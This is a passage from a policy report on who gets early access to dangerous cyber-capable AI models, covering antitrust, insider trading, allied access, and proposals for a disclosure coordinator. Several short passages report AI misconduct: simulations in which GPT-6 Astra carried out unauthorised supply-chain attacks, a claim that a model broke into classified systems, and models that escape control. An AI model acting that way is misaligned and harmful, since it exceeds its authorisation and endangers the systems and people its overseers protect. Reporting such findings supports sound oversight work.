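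Companies that wanted to delay a release together would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. The bill requires no approval or waiting period, so they could start as soon as they sent the notice. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them, for example by showing that the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall. The notices would stay secret, so a smaller competitor might never learn that the leading companies had agreed to wait. Under Latta's version, the companies would also have to notify the FTC, and either agency could seek an injunction.

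*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) emphasises the bill's explicit bans on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. In the bill's text, those bans apply only to the part on sharing information. Companies that delayed a release would still have to show that they did so only to reduce a security risk, but the bill doesn't explicitly prohibit using a joint delay as a boycott. The bans also omit customer lists and future competitive plans, both of which the 2015 Act names.

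Supporters include Google and Health-ISAC, which shares security information among healthcare organisations. Health-ISAC argues that hospitals would benefit from warnings that developers now hesitate to give. Encode AI, an advocacy group, says that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if the legal risk were removed.

Sources disagree about how much the law deters companies from cooperating. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation. Miller, a lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's record supports Miller on jailbreaks and flaws, but it provides little evidence about joint delays, where companies have much better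 reason to worry.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another objected that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety gains against lost competition. That objection is strong, and it suggests that any order to delay across the industry should come from a legislature or a safety regulator.

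A US exemption would not bind the European Commission, so developers that sell in Europe would still need to satisfy EU law. EU law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share and go no further than necessary.

### What chosen customers gain

A developer that gives only some companies early access also affects competition among its customers. The most obvious gain for the companies with access is a safer product. Mozilla could search Firefox for flaws with Mythos Preview, while the maker of a small browser outside the programme had to use weaker tools. Repairs to shared open-source code help outsiders too, but repairs to a company's own code help only that company and its customers.

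Partners' engineers also learn how to direct the model, weed out false reports and turn findings into patches, and they keep those skills after the model goes on sale. Anthropic's usage credits let many of them learn at little cost.

Security companies probably gain the most from early access because they sell protection. For example, a hospital that can't get OpenAI's cyber models itself has to hire one of OpenAI's partners to benefit from them. A smaller security company without that access may lose the contract even if it is just as competent. Its best hope is to qualify under the application schemes Anthropic and OpenAI now run, but by then the larger firms will have had months to sign up customers.

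### Trading on a finding

News of a dangerous capability can move share prices, as Fortune's report on Mythos did in March 2026. Someone who knew beforehand and bet $10 million against the security companies whose shares fell would have made between $500,000 and $1.1 million. There is no public evidence that anyone did this, but early recipients include JPMorganChase, and large banks routinely trade shares.

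In the United States it is illegal to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. A promise to keep a finding secret normally creates that duty. Suppose a bank's security team learns under embargo that a model can break a widely used product, and a team member sells shares in the product's maker. The seller would be in serious legal trouble even though the tip came from the AI developer and not from the company whose shares were sold. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), which concerned a lawyer who bought shares in a takeover target after learning of the bid from his law firm's client.

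EU law goes further and bars anyone from trading on what they know, or should know, is inside information, whether or not they promised to keep it secret.

A listed company faces a different problem when the finding is about its own product, because its executives know of serious flaws before the shareholders do. In November 2017 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold about $24 million of Intel stock, five months after Google told the company about Spectre and Meltdown. Intel said the sale was unrelated and followed a pre-arranged plan, though Krzanich adopted that plan only in October. US companies have to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but a flaw that nobody has exploited usually isn't an incident. A company can therefore lawfully keep a flaw under embargo, as long as the people who know about it don't trade the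 company's stock.

The usual precaution is to separate those people from everyone who trades and to keep a list of their names. Banks do this when they advise on mergers. But a merger affects only two or three companies, and the bank can stop its staff from trading in those shares. A general hacking ability could affect almost any listed company, and a bank can't stop trading altogether, so it has to rely on very few people knowing. That is difficult if thousands of employees at the partner companies can use the model.

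### When refusing access could be unlawful

US law makes it very hard for a company that can't get a model to sue the developer, because even a monopolist can generally choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped selling a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Supreme Court has since described that case as at or near the limit of the law. Unlike the owner of the fourth mountain, a company that never had access to Mythos Preview couldn't point to an earlier arrangement that Anthropic had ended.

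EU law gives a rejected company somewhat better chances. Traditionally, a dominant company had to share something only if competitors could not do without it. In 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed that test in a case about Google's Android Auto, which connects phones to cars. It held that when a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders to use, refusing an outsider access can be unlawful even if the outsider could survive without it. A developer that offers its model to hundreds of businesses might fall under this rule. But the court also accepted that a company may refuse access that would endanger the platform's security, and AI developers give security as their reason for refusing.

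A security company that sells code scanning would probably have the strongest claim of harm to competition. Anthropic's Claude Security competes with such products, so if Anthropic refused the company direct access to Mythos 5, it would be denying a competitor a key tool.

Even that company would have trouble proving its case. It would first have to show that Anthropic dominates a market, even though OpenAI reached a similar level within weeks. It would also have to show that the security reason was a pretext, and the developer holds most of the evidence about the model's dangers. Such a case takes years, so the head start would be over long before a court ruled.

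If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to refuse the same security company, that would be a boycott, which courts treat much more harshly than one company's decision to refuse. Three large security firms appear on both developers' lists, but this doesn't show such an agreement, since both developers had obvious reasons to pick them.

### Who saw the White House framework

When the White House previewed its unpublished framework to chosen companies in August, it mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to a Semafor report relayed by Stan. In September, a coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for the framework's release. The coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies while everyone else has to guess.

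Companies that have read the framework can schedule their tests and launches around the government's review, while others may find out late that their models need to be reviewed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Executive Order 14409 sets no deadline for the government to answer a developer, and that developers have little scope to challenge a decision that their model is covered. An unexpected two-month wait is a nuisance for a company with several products on sale, but it could put a start-up with only one product out of business.

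The disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. If the leaks are right and the framework exempts at least some open models, many open-source developers have no review to prepare for. But they can't confirm that, or find out how long the exemption will last, without reading the document. Access also has drawbacks for the companies that get it. Wilson Sonsini warns that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and keep working with the government.

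Antitrust law gives the excluded developers almost no recourse. It doesn't apply to the federal government, and the Supreme Court has long protected companies that lobby for rules that hurt their competitors. The excluded developers would benefit more if the government published who may apply, how long a review takes and what data a developer must hand over. The case for keeping the benchmark secret doesn't extend to these details, because publishing them wouldn't reveal any of the tests.

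### How to limit the advantage

Developers can fairly reply that security requires a short list of recipients. That explains why most companies have to wait, but not why one security firm gets access before an equally careful competitor. If developers published their criteria, the rejected firm could check whether it met them.

Time limits on selective access help too, since an advantage that lasts six weeks distorts a market much less than one that lasts a year. But a fixed date could force a developer to widen access before it is safe. The developer could instead let partners use the model to protect their own systems at once, but bar them from selling services based on it until competitors can apply for access. Customers that need those services immediately, such as hospitals, would then have to wait.

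When rivals exchange sensitive information, the standard precaution is a clean team, a small group with no role in pricing, sales or product planning. The team receives the information and passes on only what colleagues need, such as an instruction to test for a certain ability. This suits a large company with a separate security department, but it is harder for an AI developer whose safety researchers also help build the next model, because they can't forget what they have learned about a competitor's model.

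Before sharing findings, companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Several members of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel favoured this, although one doubted that today's agencies would handle it well. Such letters don't stop private lawsuits, and they normally take months, which could use up the whole head start. In March 2020, however, the agencies promised to answer requests about joint work on the pandemic within seven days of getting the necessary information.

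US law already has a stronger tool for a joint delay. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials would supervise the companies' meetings, which answers part of Ferguson's objection. Drawing up such an agreement takes time, so developers and the government would need to have one in place before a test produced a finding that called for it.

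## Who is left out?

The organisations least able to defend themselves are seldom early recipients. A developer with a few weeks to spare wants recipients that can keep a secret and act on it quickly, and both take money and staff. Anthropic's first recipients for Mythos Preview were about 50 industry partners, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. The security controls Anthropic later required of firms that want to write exploits are sensible, but a hospital with two IT staff would probably fail most of them. Yet the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly hit neglected systems, which are common in organisations with so few IT staff.

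### Three grounds for early notice

An organisation can claim early notice based on need, capacity to act or contribution. Need is the harm it would suffer in an attack and couldn't prevent alone. Capacity is how much it could repair or shield before the findings become public. Contribution is what it gives to everyone else's defence, such as code, reports of flaws or data about attacks.

Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a free software library that reads image files. A large bank uses the library in its phone app. It could lose a lot of money, but it has hundreds of security staff who can isolate the affected machines within a day. A rural hospital has the library inside its X-ray software. An attack could close its emergency room, and the next nearest is an hour's drive away. The hospital's two IT staff can't change the software because a supplier installed it. The volunteer who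 maintains the library would lose little and works on it only at weekends, but can write the fix that the bank and the hospital both need.

| | Need | Capacity to act | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Rural hospital | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| Volunteer maintainer | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The bank, the maintainer and the hospital each come first on one ground. But if a developer gave three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the bank would win with seven points because it never comes last, ahead of the maintainer with six and the hospital with five. For the hospital to win, need would have to count more than three times as much as each of the other grounds. So a developer could take all three grounds seriously and still end up with a list of large companies.

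Funding can also increase capacity. If somebody paid the maintainer to work on the library full time for a month, the maintainer would probably overtake the bank on capacity and rank first overall.

The three also need different things. The hospital could do almost nothing with the details of the flaw. It needs its supplier to have an update ready and somebody to install it. The maintainer needs the details at once, because nobody can repair the flaw permanently until there is a fix. The bank can use a warning to shield its machines in the meantime. An organisation's need is therefore a strong reason to protect it early, even though telling it early often does little to help. A programme that gave the hospital no advance notice could still treat it fairly if the fix reached the hospital as soon as it reached the bank.

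### What small operators and maintainers have received

The largest banks heard about the risks of Mythos first. Several of their chief executives discussed them at the White House with Anthropic executives, the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* dates the meeting to about a month and a half before Executive Order 14409, which mentioned community banks alongside rural hospitals and local utilities.

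The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help such operators get security tools. CISA's binding directives apply only to federal civilian agencies, so a rural hospital gets an offer of help it may not have the staff to use. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, also told budget officials to look for existing grant money for applicants developing AI tools that detect flaws. That would pay for more detection, but by then the shortage was of people to fix the flaws. The order doesn't mention open-source maintainers, though the clearinghouse it created later included open-source providers.

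The companies have offered maintainers more than the government has. Still, Anthropic gave open-source security organisations only $4 million in April, a twenty-fifth of the value of the usage credits it offered its partners and other participants. Split evenly among the more than 1,000 open-source projects Anthropic scanned, the money would have been less than $4,000 each. OpenAI later committed $1 billion, but in the form of subsidised access, training and support.

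Access to a model is of limited use to volunteers who already have more bug reports than they can handle, as many did after Anthropic's scans. They would gain more from reports that come with a tested patch, and from being paid to review them. A small operator, such as a water company, may run equipment that its supplier no longer updates. Money to replace that equipment would help the company more than any early warning.

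### The dispute over Britain's access

Even a close ally with its own testing institute can be left out. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to the UK's AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, calls this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Kelly also cites a Financial Times report that similar US organisations did get the model. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and foreign partners quickly.

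OpenAI handled its own launch that week differently. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "critical" for cyber capability, before its public release and with the filters for cyber misuse turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Britain therefore had its own evidence about Astra but none about Mythos 5.1.

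On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report the next day. Politico also reported that Anthropic seemed to have complied so far, which suggests that the request came before Mythos 5.1. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

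*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That concern is real if Senator Warner was right when he said in June that an Anthropic model had broken into classified systems. But a senior official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch and tested Astra before its September release. The official's statement fits those cases only if US testers had finished with each model first.

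Putting US systems first also puts allies at risk. American and British agencies run much of the same software, and attackers can use a patch to work out where the flaw was. If US agencies patched their systems before Britain knew about the flaw, British systems could be more exposed than they were before the patching. The risk is smaller if the software's maker sends the patch to everyone at once, but even then a government that wasn't warned needs longer to install it.

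On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request (relayed in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access, and was "very confident" of testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

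AISI's later work suggests that the reversal had some effect. On 1 December it published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Most such tests include a deliberately planted way in, but this one did not. Both GPT-6.2 Astra and the earlier GPT-6 Astra broke through. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the models had their cyber safeguards disabled. Customers don't get such access, so OpenAI was evidently still cooperating, although this alone doesn't show that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before the public did.

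### Other allies, and countries with no institute

The European Union has had less success than Britain. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access to Mythos in early June, shortly before the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. At the start of July, a European Commission spokesperson was still hoping to "intensify" talks with Anthropic about access through Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. In the meantime, the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A minister from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar controls and don't have rules imposed on them.

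Unlike Britain, the EU has a legal power to demand access to general-purpose models under its AI Act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this published power with the classified threshold in the US order. But the Act covers models on the European market, so the Commission has much less leverage over a model that a developer offers only to Americans.

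Most countries can't have this debate because they have no frontier AI developer and no institute to test models. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including only one from Africa, Kenya, and none from Latin America. A country outside the network would probably learn of a dangerous capability from the news.

Some of the channels for telling them already exist. Well over a hundred countries have a national team that responds to computer attacks, and health ministries already receive disease alerts from the World Health Organization (WHO). A computer response team couldn't test a model, but it could pass on a warning and tell local hospitals which software updates to install first.

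RUSI argues that exclusion will push more countries towards open-weight models and national AI projects. Singapore's programme, for example, builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These countries have other reasons to prefer open models, including price and control over their own data. But if restricted access brings open-weight developers more users and money, they could catch up sooner and shorten the head start that the restrictions were meant to protect.

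### What the institutes should tell each other

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes two tests for deciding which useful information the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network. The first is whether the information includes a company's proprietary information. The second is whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. Under this proposal, the institutes should share an item by default if the answer to both is no, hold it back for now if either answer is clearly yes, and decide uncertain cases individually.

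| Default | Categories |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons about running an institute; standards for evaluations and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed test methods; results of tests after release; results from before release, once the model is out |
| Hold back, except perhaps from trusted allies | Results before release; access to unreleased models; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; weights and other trade secrets |

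Under this scheme, the network would learn how to test for a dangerous capability but normally wouldn't hear that a test had found one until the model was on sale. Thurnherr gives two main reasons. The institutes depend on companies' goodwill, so a company that saw its results reach competitors might stop sharing them. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and leaked results could point a hostile state towards research it hadn't thought worthwhile.

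Thurnherr also sees benefits in sharing. Common standards would spare companies conflicting demands from different countries, and foreign institutes could take on some of the work. But Thurnherr considers sharing in terms of what serves Britain and the United States, so another country's need for a warning counts only indirectly, through the trust that sharing builds.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and need splitting. Separating bare warnings from full results would be a good start. The warning "A model can now find unknown flaws in the main operating systems" contains no trade secret or test method, but this scheme groups it with full pre-release results. If warnings had their own category, sharing them might become a case-by-case decision, and an institute could send this one to the whole network without naming the developer.

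The paper also assumes that Britain and the United States would both see the findings before the public does. In September 2026 the US government suspended the kind of exchange between trusted allies that Thurnherr leaves open even for the most sensitive material.

### The bargain over flu samples

Countries have settled a similar dispute before. For decades they sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories run by the WHO, which chose strains for vaccines and gave samples to manufacturers. In 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, refused to send more. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without its permission. Indonesia expected that it couldn't afford the vaccine, or that richer countries would buy it all first.

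The 2009 swine flu pandemic gave that fear some support. Rich countries had ordered most of the early vaccine in advance, and donated doses began to reach poorer countries only in 2010. In May 2011, after four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to promptly share viruses with pandemic potential, and companies that receive the samples must sign a contract promising specific benefits in return. A vaccine maker chooses at least two from a list that includes donating a tenth of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO, selling the WHO a tenth at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay half its running costs, set at $28 million a year.

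An equivalent for AI might look like this:

| | Flu framework | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders give | Virus samples, sent promptly | Reports and logs of AI-assisted attacks; tests on equipment common in their country |
| What they promise | Safe handling in laboratories | To keep embargoes, install fixes quickly and never use a finding to attack |
| What companies give | A share of vaccine, or licences | A warning by a set deadline; a tenth of subsidised access and repair work |
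| Who pays for shared work | Manufacturers pay half the network's costs | Developers pay for engineers who write and test patches for small projects |
| When companies commit | Before they receive samples | Before they receive the attack data |

A tenth of OpenAI's $1 billion would be $100 million, enough to pay for many patches. In return, developers could use the logs of attacks such as the one on a healthcare organisation in Argentina to improve their filters.

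Those left out have less bargaining power than Indonesia did. Indonesia had viruses that vaccine makers couldn't easily get elsewhere, whereas a developer can collect attack data from thousands of its customers. A volunteer maintainer has even less to withhold, because the code is already public and free to use. Excluded countries would probably have to act together, or include something developers need more, such as access to their markets. The precedent is also not fully proven, because companies have signed the contracts but no flu pandemic has yet tested whether they will deliver vaccine while their home governments are demanding it for their own citizens. Indonesia's refusal to share its viruses also made it harder for everyone to track a dangerous virus during the talks.

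### When wider notice protects nobody

Those who favour a short list can reply that fairness is worthless if the secret gets out. In the illustrative calculation about circle size, 200 recipients could expect a leak after about two and a half weeks. A rural hospital on that list would spend those weeks with a warning it couldn't use, then face attackers who knew as much as it did. It would have been safer off the list if 50 organisations had kept the secret long enough to finish the repairs. US officials also cited security in the spring when they opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, according to Tangermann in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*.

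This is a convincing argument against giving everyone the model or a list of unfixed flaws. It is much weaker against a general warning to prepare for urgent updates, which helps attackers little once they know that such models exist. It also supports limiting the number of recipients but doesn't explain why most of them should be large companies. A developer with room for 50 recipients could give ten places to maintainers of widely used code, and pay for secure computers and working time if they lack them. The leak risk would be about the same if the maintainers were as careful as the companies they replaced, and each maintainer has far fewer employees and contractors who could leak information.

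The reply also assumes that people outside the circle will get the repairs in time. For the rural hospital, that depends on its X-ray supplier. Before details of the flaw become public, the developer could ask such suppliers whether their updates are ready and help those that are behind, without telling any hospital about the flaw.

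## Who should decide the order?

Whether a large bank or a volunteer maintainer gets early notice depends partly on who draws up the list. This could be the developer, its national government, or a coordinator that doesn't sell models. In the United States, developers and the government shared the job in 2026, and neither has published how they divided it.

### The developer

A developer usually learns of a dangerous result before anyone else. Its staff know which tests they ran and how hard they tried to elicit the result, and they can restrict access the same day. An outside body would first have to receive a report, understand it and agree on a response. Even the 2024 proposal for Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, which would have a public office pass findings to defenders, counts developers among those best placed to act on them.

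OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in June that letting the government approve early users was "not our preferred long-term model", according to Hiru News.

The main objection to letting the developer decide is that it has a stake in the choice. It sells the model and may want to please particular customers, or it may prefer to tell nobody. The 2024 proposal lists several reasons why companies hesitate to report a finding to the government, including bad publicity and the fear that an agency with weak security will leak their trade secrets. Even checking a finding could sometimes be a crime, since a person who prompts a model to work out classified facts about nuclear weapons might face penalties under the Atomic Energy Act.

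Developers can reply that they would suffer badly if a criminal used their model, and that they have already given up sales to prevent it. Anthropic, for example, chose not to sell Mythos Preview to everyone in April. That is good evidence that a developer will hold a model back even when doing so costs it money. It is much weaker evidence that a developer will choose the right order of recipients, because the developer loses nothing by putting a big customer ahead of a small open-source project.

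### The national government

A government knows things about attackers that companies don't. A developer can measure how much its model helps with a virus protocol, but it doesn't have the intelligence on who is trying to make the virus. War on the Rocks argues that information about threats such as chemical and nuclear weapons is often highly classified, and that the United States can't assess these threats properly without shared data and joint analysis. A government can also order people to act, and voters can remove it.

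Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the US arrangement has become a licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorized. He says the administration now sets the standards models must meet, decides who gets early access and controls when companies may release them. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the threat of punishment makes them work as a licensing system together. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" limit on its own models.

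Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a White House that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could also block one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which the president has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but no published rule would prevent either.

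The Center is a political opponent of the administration, though Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Critics on the right have used similar language. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order created "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner used the licensing label again in Lawfare in October, so that article isn't independent support for it.

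The White House denies that it approves model releases. After news reports said it had given GPT-5.6 a "green light" in July, an official replied: "No such permission is required or granted." According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the official added that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary. The official also pointed out that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

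That describes the order accurately, but other accounts suggest that the government had more control in practice. The Information reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House approved these customers. Both statements could be true if the official meant only the general launch and Altman only the preview.

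The official's reply also doesn't address the directive against Anthropic, which was binding and rested on export controls. The order's ban on licensing could not have stopped it. A company that had just seen a competitor receive such a directive had good reason to treat a polite request as an instruction. "Licensing" is even too generous a word in one respect, since an ordinary licence comes with a published standard and usually a right of appeal.

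The government was also poorly prepared. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained that it had not hired the experts it needed and now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS.

Government review also uses up time. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model four to seven months after the closed one, as the UK AISI estimates, a full 30-day review before the partners get access could take between a seventh and a quarter of the time available. The government can protect its own systems during those 30 days, but a hospital's software supplier can't start. Just Security notes that the order doesn't make clear what happens to the government's access after the 30 days.

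Supporters of government control can answer that most of these faults come from the lack of a law, which Congress could pass. A law would do less to fix the government's conflict of interest, since the agency that judges a model's danger may also want to use the model for spying.

### A coordinator

The 2024 proposal would separate the people who find a dangerous capability from those who pass on the warning and those who respond. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee, is a shorter version published by the Federation of American Scientists.

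The proposed coordinator would be independent in a limited sense. Its funding and staffing would be meant to keep it impartial, but it would preferably be part of the US government. If that proved impossible, an outside body could do the job, such as MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, or the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. An outside body could start without a new law and might hire more easily, but it might need protection from antitrust claims if it passed information between developers.

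Kraprayoon and colleagues' first choice is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. It received reports on dangerous capabilities under the revoked 2023 executive order. That choice looks less attractive after June 2026, because a company may be reluctant to voluntarily report a dangerous result to an office that could help ban its model. Kraprayoon and colleagues also consider what is now CAISI, and count its lack of regulatory power as an advantage for this reason.

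Anyone who finds a dangerous capability could report it, including a developer's staff, contracted testers such as METR, government testers and independent researchers. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train would have to report their results. Reports would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, since a thief could use them to build a competing model.

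**What the coordinator checks.** The coordinator would confirm that the finder had put the result in the right category, so that a biology finding didn't go to cyber specialists. It would then judge the report's urgency, giving priority to finders with a good record. The proposal suggests adapting CISA's scale for software flaws, which runs from "Track" (keep watching) to "Act". The coordinator wouldn't normally repeat the test, because the agency leading the response would verify the result.

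Defenders would receive reports through working groups of agencies, companies and civil society groups, with one working group for each type of risk. The health department would lead on biological weapons, CISA on cyberattacks and the nuclear security agency on nuclear weapons. The coordinator would send a report to everyone in the relevant group at once. If hundreds of people could die, the president and the National Security Council would take over. No existing agency is an obvious choice to lead on models that act autonomously or escape control, so the coordinator would lead that group itself.

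The proposal would give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. It doesn't set a publication date or specify who decides when the defenders have finished. It suggests deadlines for developers to report findings, but a reported finding could then circulate among agencies for years.

The office would need about 15 people and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies. That estimate holds only if the office receives findings about capabilities and someone else handles individual flaws, of which Glasswing's partners found thousands.

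### One finding, from researcher to response

In the proposal's example, a company has built an AI tool that designs viruses, and each version produces more designs that work. Before the latest version goes on sale, university researchers discover that, with extra training, it can also produce designs that DNA sellers' screening software would miss. Experts expect others to build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

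1. The researchers tell the company, which must report to the coordinator. If the company stays silent, the researchers can use a protected channel to report it themselves.
2. The coordinator confirms that this is a biological risk and alerts the group led by the health department.
3. A secure government laboratory checks whether the finding is real.
4. The group asks the company to limit the tool to people at recognised institutions with a good reason to use it. It also works with DNA sellers on better screening.
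5. Other members explore whether the tool could speed up work on vaccines.

The coordinator helps most with the second step. The Microsoft team behind the DNA screening study had to work out for itself whom to tell, and it had good contacts that an unknown university team might lack.

In December 2026, a university team would still have trouble, because the threshold and the clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 cover only cyber risks.

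| Part of the proposal | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to report dangerous results to the federal government | None |
| Coordinator | Gold Eagle, for software flaws only |
| Government testers | CAISI, and the NSA for cyber capabilities |
| Working groups for each risk | Gold Eagle partly fills this role for cyber; the order creates no equivalent for biology |
| Shared scale of severity | A secret threshold for cyber, and a draft scale for jailbreaks |
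| Legal protection for companies that share | A temporary law that probably doesn't cover many capability findings |
| Rule for telling the public | No federal rule |

Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks* reports that after Mythos Preview, the institute, where Kraprayoon and colleagues work, again asked the White House to improve information sharing between agencies and companies. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* suggests a simpler substitute, a weekly council where developers' technical leaders and security officials would review incidents and new capabilities. A council could start quickly, but it would have no one representing hospitals or software maintainers.

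Critics could object that a coordinator adds a step when time is short and creates one very attractive target for spies. Under the proposal, anyone could still contact an agency directly, and the coordinator would collect only the details it needs to sort reports. This answers the objection about delay fairly well, but theft remains a concern because even short descriptions of every dangerous capability in the country would be worth stealing.

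### Outside assessors and published criteria

A more modest reform would leave the government in charge but let outsiders check its work. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the cyber standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

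Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run for the government, as assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check a cloud service before the government uses it. The extra step would take time and money, which Liu considers manageable.

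Such centres would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as dependent on federal support and tied long-term to their sponsoring agency, although one presumed benefit of that tie is objective advice. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so under Liu's plan the department would choose who checks one of its own agencies. Liu considers it an advantage that the centres already work with the agencies behind the benchmark, but this could also make them slow to criticise those agencies. Having Congress or the Commerce Department appoint the assessors would reduce this problem.

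The second half of Liu's proposal covers who gets early access. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that houses CAISI, would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means judging organisations by the work they do. A rule might admit anyone who maintains software that hospitals rely on and can release a fix within ten days. That could include a small project but exclude a large company that only uses the software.

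Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, but they wouldn't settle every case. If 300 organisations qualified for 50 places, somebody would still have to choose, and the criteria would help only if they included a way to rank applicants.

### What Congress might require

Senators argued in a letter to the administration, quoted by MeriTalk, that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating these models "requires a statutory framework". Several bills would create one, but they deal mostly with testing and stopping models and less with who gets them first.

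The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

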